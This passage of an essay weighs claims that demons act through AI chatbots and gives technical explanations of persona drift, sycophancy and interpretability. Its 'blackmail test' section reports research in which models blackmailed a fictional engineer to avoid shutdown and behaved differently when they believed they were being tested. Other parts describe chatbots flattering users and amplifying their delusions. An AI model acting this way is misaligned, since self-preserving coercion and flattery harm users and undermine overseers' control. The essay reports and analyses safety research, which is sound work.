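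Costello wrote his Patheos essay in December 2024, six months before Hill's report. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old, had died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother was suing. Costello names Dreher and Kingsnorth as people who have suggested that spirits may work through AI. He then gives three explanations for why such chatbots disturb people.

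Costello considers three possible explanations. The first is that AI models sound human, which he considers a deception even without anything supernatural. The second, which he calls perhaps the "more logical and mundane" explanation, is that users' prompts bring out the worst of what people have written, because the model learned from all of it. The third is that spirits are involved. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus sends demons into a herd of pigs, and Costello asks why beings that can enter a pig couldn't enter a highly intelligent machine.

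The pagan statues Dreher cites are a better precedent for his claim than the pigs that demons enter in the Gospels. The early Christians he quotes thought the statues were lifeless, so on their view a machine wouldn't need a mind to be useful to a demon. The pigs are a doubtful precedent because a pig is alive and has experiences, and people dispute whether a chatbot has any.

He opens the essay by asserting that demons are using AI to try to harm or kill people, and ends with a warning about deception that he says holds "regardless of whether" they are. His evidence fits the later position better. For instance, he notes that when the reporter Kevin Roose changed the subject to buying a rake, Microsoft's chatbot went back to acting like a search engine, but only after several more declarations of love. This suggests that the prompts mattered. The earlier declarations were still part of the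 text that the model was continuing, which may explain a delay that could look like stubbornness.

Mere Orthodoxy's *Augustine, AI, and the Demon Heuristic* comes closer to offering a test. The "demon heuristic" describes a being that preaches love and enlightenment, then suddenly stops pretending and jeers. The essay's example is "petertodd", a string of characters that older GPT models often refused to repeat. When prompted with it, they sometimes wrote about a goddess called Leilan and sometimes produced horrors, including a devil eating his own son. The Lost Word's *On Brainworms* uses the same case to argue that people do meet "an entity" of some kind in machine-generated text, and that it can resemble the demons of Christian tradition.

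Engineers usually attribute the erratic output from such strings to their rarity in the training data, which leaves the model with hardly any training on how to handle them. The heuristic also requires a comparison that neither essay makes. Kindly strangers who turn out to be monsters are common in fiction, so a model trained on fiction will sometimes write one. Treating the switch as a sign of a demon would require showing that it happens more often, or differently, than the training text would lead one to expect.

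Some Christians who accepted the possibility also warned against dwelling on it. Crisis Magazine's *Unholy Ghost in the Machine?* (2023) discusses an interview in which the exorcist Dan Reehil and Michael Knowles, a host at the conservative Daily Wire, talked about demons in AI. The writer reasoned that demons can attach to cursed objects and that the internet runs on physical servers, so an infestation is possible. The same reasoning would apply to any physical device. But he told readers not to live in "extreme paranoia", and he reported Reehil's view that a constant, anxious fear of demons would be a victory for them.

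Reehil's warning came more than a year before *Living in Wonder* and wasn't about Dreher. But Dreher has agreed with a description of himself as someone who "often speaks of AI as a portal to the demonic", so the advice seems to apply to him. Among Christians who named Dreher, Brad East made the sharpest complaint about credulity, but he was writing about aliens and Silicon Valley.

### Secular ridicule

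The secular writers who laughed at the idea mostly targeted people other than Dreher. We Hunted the Mammoth's *Anti-trans crusader Michael Knowles thinks literal demons live inside artificial intelligence* (2023) criticized Knowles's account of a woman whose chatbot companion confessed, within eleven messages, to cheating on her. The woman supposed that the chatbot had picked this up from the internet, while Knowles suggested that demons were responsible. The blog sided with the woman. People write a great deal about infidelity, so a program that learns from their writing will write about it too.

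Zack Duncan, a Christian author, suspected demonic influence when an image generator drew oddly cartoonish pictures in response to his requests for scenes of Satan's defeat. In *More and More Christians Say AI Is Demonic*, a July 2025 article for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai thought it more likely that the company had restricted images involving Satan. Duncan's experience supports her explanation, because he got around the problem by rewording his requests. That would work against a filter that reacts to particular words, but presumably not against a demon.

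Roll to Disbelieve (2025), a blog by an ex-Christian who calls herself Captain Cassidy, starts from Hill's report and collects examples of Christian alarm from Reddit, Twitter and other blogs. In a 2023 poll on a forum for Orthodox Christians, more people voted that AI could be demon-possessed than voted that it couldn't. Cassidy attributes the alarm to evangelicals always needing a villain. She recalls that when she worked at a virtual reality game in a shopping mall in 1993 and 1994, evangelicals regularly lectured her that it was demonic.

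Her theory about villains doesn't show whether the belief is true, since people can hold a true belief for a bad reason. It also fits Dreher awkwardly, because he is Orthodox. The memory of the mall is a better argument than the theory she draws from it. If some Christians raise the same alarm about each new technology, a listener can learn very little about AI from it. Dreher would need to explain what sets AI apart, and his answer is that a chatbot replies.

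Al-Sibai and Cassidy also blur distinctions that their subjects made. Al-Sibai quotes the English pastor Tim Suffield asking why AI wouldn't be full of demons if the air is. Cassidy quotes a blogger, apparently the same man, who suspects that calling AI an actual demon is "a category mistake" and thinks that spiritual powers influence both the user and the technology. That view is much closer to the First Things position than to the idea that a demon inhabits the machine.

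Al-Sibai also suggested that some people who spread the idea might only want attention, as in the exorcism shows that have become popular entertainment, but she named no one who did. She compared the Christians to the people in stories like Hill's and saw little difference except that the Christians call the entities demons. But Torres and Allyson trusted what they were talking to, while the Christians she quotes want people to keep away from it.

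It may be too quick to call the belief a delusion. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* (Treasure, 2025), in the Journal for the Study of Religious Experience, describes people with spiritual beliefs about AI who show no signs of paranoia or clinical delusion. These cases don't show that the beliefs are true or how common such people are, but they do mean that critics can't use a diagnosis in place of an argument against the beliefs.

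In *A Demon in a Box?*, an essay for the MIT Press Reader, Shira Chess takes the imagery seriously without believing in demons. She begins with a wine cabinet that a man listed on eBay in 2003 with a warning that a malicious spirit was trapped inside. She also observes that technology leaders keep giving AI a spiritual meaning. Christians who talk about demons in AI may have got some of their language from the people who build it.

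## Technical explanations and Dreher's replies, up to 2026

Critics who laughed at the idea of demons in chatbots rarely explained in detail why a chatbot would call itself a demon. No AI researcher or engineer seems to have answered Dreher by name. The closest reply is *Sense & Insentience*, a 2024 essay in Salvo by a Christian software engineer who once worked at Amazon. It responds generally to people who call ChatGPT demonic.

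### Why a chatbot may call itself a demon

The engineer compares typing a prompt to pressing piano keys, since the prompt sets off a chain of calculations that ends in a reply. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. When someone uses the chatbot, the program uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next word, picks a word, adds it to the text and starts again. If the earlier text changes, the probabilities change too, even though the weights stay the same.

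After this training alone, a model would continue a horror story as readily as a recipe. Companies therefore train it further, on sample conversations and ratings of its replies, so that it usually writes as one character, a helpful assistant. They also start the conversation with instructions that the user normally doesn't see. *Human-Like Machines*, an essay by a Christian writer in the newsletter The Human Part, describes a meeting where Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked guests how to form an AI's character. They discussed, for example, how to make it helpful without being manipulative.

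Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, explained the aim to The New Yorker in a passage that Dreher quoted in February 2026: "We want an author who only ever writes about one character." A product that imitates celebrities, like the one in Davidson's version of the boy's story, is more like an author who writes about anyone.

The assistant character can also slip during an ordinary conversation. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 different characters. They found a direction in that activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its assistant role. When they pushed the activity away from the assistant end, the models more readily identified as other beings, and a hard push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Conversations about coding kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional conversations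 tended to move them away from it, as did questions about the model's own nature, which would include a boy asking a chatbot whether it is a spirit.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, makes the problem worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. The company said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other training signals that had limited flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, so training on such ratings will tend to produce more flattery. A chatbot trained this way may agree with a user who suspects that a demon is present.

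### An invented conversation

The following conversation is made up, but it follows the outline of the 2023 video. A thirteen-year-old called Ben is using an app that imitates famous people. The app has hidden instructions to be playful, stay in character and keep the user entertained.

Ben gets bored with the pop star he has chosen and asks who made it. The true answer is a software company, but that would break character, so the program produces the teasing line "Nobody made me, I've always been here" instead. That line becomes part of the text the program has to continue, and a later answer that mentions engineers would contradict it.

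Ben then asks the program whether it is a spirit without a body. It replies "Yes, in a way" and adds that it is thousands of years old. The "yes" fits the text better than a flat denial because a program has no body and the previous reply described something ancient that nobody made.

Ben asks whether it is a good spirit or a bad one, without allowing for "neither". In the stories, sermons and film scripts that the model learned from, ancient bodiless beings who start talking to children are quite often demons. If the word "demon" had one chance in a million of appearing in the reply to Ben's first question, it might now have one chance in three, though these numbers are also invented. The program writes that some people would call it a demon.

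Ben types that he knew it and asks who the character's father is. His excitement shows that he likes the story, and since the character is now a demon, Satan is the obvious name for its father.

Finally, Ben asks whether it is going to hurt him. The company has trained the model heavily against threatening people, and this training still affects the reply despite the change of character. So the demon promises not to hurt him, adds a smiley face and asks what he is afraid of. One would expect a model with an assistant's manners to play a devil this way, though the "nice demon" is perhaps the strangest detail of the real case. Chatbots also often end a reply with a question to keep the conversation going, which explains the demon's questions about the boy that Davidson found sinister.

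The real conversation may have gone differently. If a transcript showed the boy asking for help with fractions and the chatbot naming Satan as its father, leading questions couldn't explain the answer, and an investigator would have to look at the app's hidden instructions or its training.

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with scripted users. They ran sixteen twelve-turn conversations with eight models, in which the simulated user became steadily more delusional. They scored each reply from 0, if it brought the user back to reality, to 2, if it amplified the delusion. The average was 0.91, so the typical reply more or less went along with the delusion. The models offered help or a warning in little more than a third of the turns that called for one. The test shows that a chatbot can keep going along with a delusion as it worsens, but it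 can't show how many real users become deluded.

The Salvo engineer claims more than this explanation requires when he writes that models are only calculators that "primarily regurgitate" likely strings of text. This understates what current systems can do. Companies also train them with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and they can solve problems whose solutions nobody had written down. But the explanation of Ben's conversation doesn't depend on the model being stupid, since a more capable model could play a demon better.

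### What the makers do not understand

Someone who accepts all this could still point out that the people who build these systems admit they don't fully understand them. Dreher came close to this argument in his February 2026 post, where he recommended the New Yorker article as a report on Anthropic's struggle to understand what Claude "even is".

Engineers know every weight and every operation that turns a prompt into a reply, but they often can't say in ordinary terms why those billions of operations produced one reply and not another. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and they have had some success. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how a version of Claude wrote rhyming verse and found that it selected possible rhyme words before starting the line. The paper also reported that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter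 of the prompts tried, and that even then it captured a fraction of what the model was doing. Methods have improved since, but at the end of 2026 nobody has a complete account of how any large model works.

One of their results bears directly on chatbots that "confess". When the model added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. That was a plausible explanation of addition, but it didn't match the model's calculation. Since a model can be wrong about how it does arithmetic, a chatbot's account of its parentage deserves little trust.

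However, models' reports about themselves sometimes have value. The New Yorker passage that Dreher quoted describes an experiment in which Lindsey planted the idea of imminent shutdown in Claude's internal activity and asked how it felt. The reply described disquiet, as if "standing at the edge of a great unknown". In a 2025 paper on the same technique, Lindsey found that the best model correctly detected a planted concept only about 20 percent of the time. He told The New Yorker that the models' self-awareness had improved in a way he hadn't expected, but also said, "I don't think there's anything mystical going on here". Dreher quoted both remarks but did not comment on the second.

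Some behavior has surprised the makers. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude talked to each other with no task, they nearly always turned to consciousness and often ended in spiritual language about cosmic unity. Nobody had trained them to do this. In the Church Times, the columnist Andrew Brown discussed an earlier case in which Claude, in a conversation with the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, took on the voice of a Hindu divinity and promised to "SHATTER you with GNOSIS". Brown traced this language to second-rate science fiction and New Age writing in the training text. He added that users have absorbed the same ideas, so whatever the machine produces will make some sense to them. That seems a good explanation of the vocabulary, but it doesn't explain why two copies of Claude turn to spiritual language so reliably when left alone.

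Such a gap would count as evidence for a spirit only if it were more likely with a spirit than without one. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of a demon after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | demon) ÷ P(evidence | no demon)

A system with billions of weights would be about equally hard to understand with or without a demon using it, so the difficulty doesn't change the odds that one is. Someone who already thought demons in AI were likely can go on thinking so, but the engineers' ignorance gives him no new reason to. A chatbot's confession is also weak evidence when the user has asked leading questions, because those questions make a confession quite likely even without a demon. If demons are as good at deception as Christians believe, a confession may even be less likely when a demon is present.

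An engineer who had saved the weights, the full text and the random numbers used to pick each word could also run the calculation again. If the same reply came out, apart from small rounding differences between computers, that would show the arithmetic was enough to produce it. A believer could answer that the demon had influenced the random numbers or the people who wrote the training text. That might be true, but examining the machine couldn't reveal it.

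A Mere Orthodoxy essay on the "demon heuristic" argues more loosely for keeping the possibility open. It recalls that Marie Curie attended séances, that the chemist August Kekulé said a dream of a snake gave him the structure of benzene, and that the rocket pioneer Jack Parsons was an occultist. It concludes only that a demonic element in AI is "not unthinkable". But chemists confirmed benzene's ring structure by testing it, and Kekulé's dream has no bearing on whether it is correct.

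### The blackmail test

Dreher's February post also reproduces Miles Deutscher's list of AI safety incidents, which had three million views on X. Dreher told readers that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had confirmed every claim in it. The list includes an incident in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which is a reason to doubt it as a fact-checker.

According to the first item, Anthropic told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude found evidence of an engineer's affair in company emails and chose blackmail in 84 percent of the tests. The figure is correct and comes from the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but the list omits how Anthropic built the test. The company, the engineer and the affair were fictional. Claude played an assistant at the company and was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of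 its actions for its goals. It then received emails implying that a new system would replace it and others revealing that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail him or accept replacement. The 84 percent applied when the emails said that the new system shared Claude's values. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as writing to managers to plead its case.

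The test showed that a capable model with access to email and a reason to avoid replacement would often threaten someone, which is serious even though no one was harmed. A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), gave similar scenarios to sixteen models from several companies and found blackmail by models from every company. When Claude was also asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The behavior is therefore hard to dismiss as a response to being tested.

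The results still don't support the literal claim. The blackmail rate rose and fell with details of the prompt, as one would expect if the model was continuing the situation it had been given. Lindsey, continuing the remark about the author, said that an author who gets bored with the assistant might decide that the story would be better with "a bit of blackmail". Dreher printed that remark a few lines below the list. He used the list to argue that people will go on building AI even if it is bad for them, "because we can", and didn't present it as proof of demons.

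### The Atlantic profile

The post mainly discussed Robert F. Worth's profile of Dreher in the March 2026 issue of The Atlantic. Worth presents Dreher as a voice of the cultural despair among religious conservatives. Worth, whom Dreher describes as a liberal and not a religious believer, spent five days with him in France. Several pilgrims rushed up to greet Dreher outside a Paris church as a pilgrimage to Chartres set off. Worth was surprised that Dreher published four columns of several thousand words each during those five days. He noticed that warnings about "demons lurking in our cellphones and laptops" seemed to resonate with Dreher's younger French readers.

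In a passage Dreher quotes, Worth wrote that he had come to see the demonic in Dreher's work as partly a metaphor, "a way of talking about the psychic disturbances of our age". He thought Dreher at his best could shed light on those disturbances in terms that weren't narrowly religious, and that even some thinkers on the left shared the unease Dreher described.

Dreher first thought Worth had got this wrong, since the profile makes clear that he "absolutely" believes in demons. On a second reading he found it plausible. He said AI "could be" a vector for literal demons, but even if it isn't, it will work metaphorically as a bodiless intelligence that people come to treat as a god or a demon.

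Worth suggested that when Dreher says "demon", he is partly talking about loneliness, anger and confusion. Dreher agreed only that AI might resemble a demon in its effects without being connected to one, without changing his claims about demons themselves. This separated his warning about AI from the literal claim, so the warning can survive if the literal claim is false. Dreher doesn't appear to have published a fuller answer to the technical explanation since then.

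Damon Linker, a liberal writer who has been friends with Dreher for nearly 25 years, called the profile "really excellent". In *Rod Dreher's Exile*, Linker (2026) agreed with Worth that Dreher gives a full portrait of a despair that has helped prepare the way for tyranny. He also wrote that he feels he understands Dreher on a deep, spiritual level. If Linker and Worth are right, despair may help explain why Dreher finds a dark reading of AI convincing. That wouldn't settle whether the reading is true, since a despairing person can still be right.

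### People who treat AI as a god

The technical explanation answers the part of the literal claim that rests on chatbots' strange replies. It does not affect the user-centred account, since the First Things essay already grants that ChatGPT is only statistics. It gives the figurative claim some support, because the features that let a chatbot convincingly play a demon also let it play a god.

People responded this way to far simpler programs. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, and found that users began to think of it as a person. This disturbed him so much that he wrote a book against the illusion in 1976. Schneier on Security's *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024) compares people's tendency to imagine intelligence in anything that can hold a conversation to seeing faces in objects. The Salvo engineer observes that self-driving cars, which also run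 on AI, caused much less alarm. He thinks the difference is that chatbots talk, and that stories going back to the snake in Eden have taught people to be wary of non-human things that talk.

Later examples are more openly religious. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes a chatbot Jesus that takes confessions. It also recalls Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he said in 2022 that its LaMDA model was conscious and that he had been teaching it to meditate. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) reports on an AI-generated religion with human devotees and its own cryptocurrency token. Some of its followers and researchers say they have found "quasi-autonomous mythological entities" inside language models. In January 2026 the blogger Currier quoted a New York Times essay that said people now talk about AI in "the language and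 habits of mind we normally reserve for deities", often without noticing any link to religion.

These examples fit Dreher's prediction about gods better than his prediction about demons, because most of the people in them trust or revere the machine. Most people who say "please" to a chatbot don't worship it, and the examples don't show how common reverence is.

The Salvo engineer writes that if anything about AI is demonic, a "prime suspect" is whoever is behind the propaganda that presents chatbots as oracles. One possible example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who RAND notes has described AI as "the arrival of an alien intelligence". Dreher thinks that aliens are demons, so he would understand that phrase differently from most of Schmidt's audience.

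Dreher's political fears are also connected to what people do with AI. He told Douthat on *Interesting Times*, a New York Times podcast, that he was worried about "Weimar America", the theme of his next book. He meant that the United States might slide into tyranny as Germany did after the 1920s. In his introduction, Douthat connects this fear with the dangers of granting "godlike powers to our technology". A government that gave a machine such powers could do great harm even if no demon were involved.
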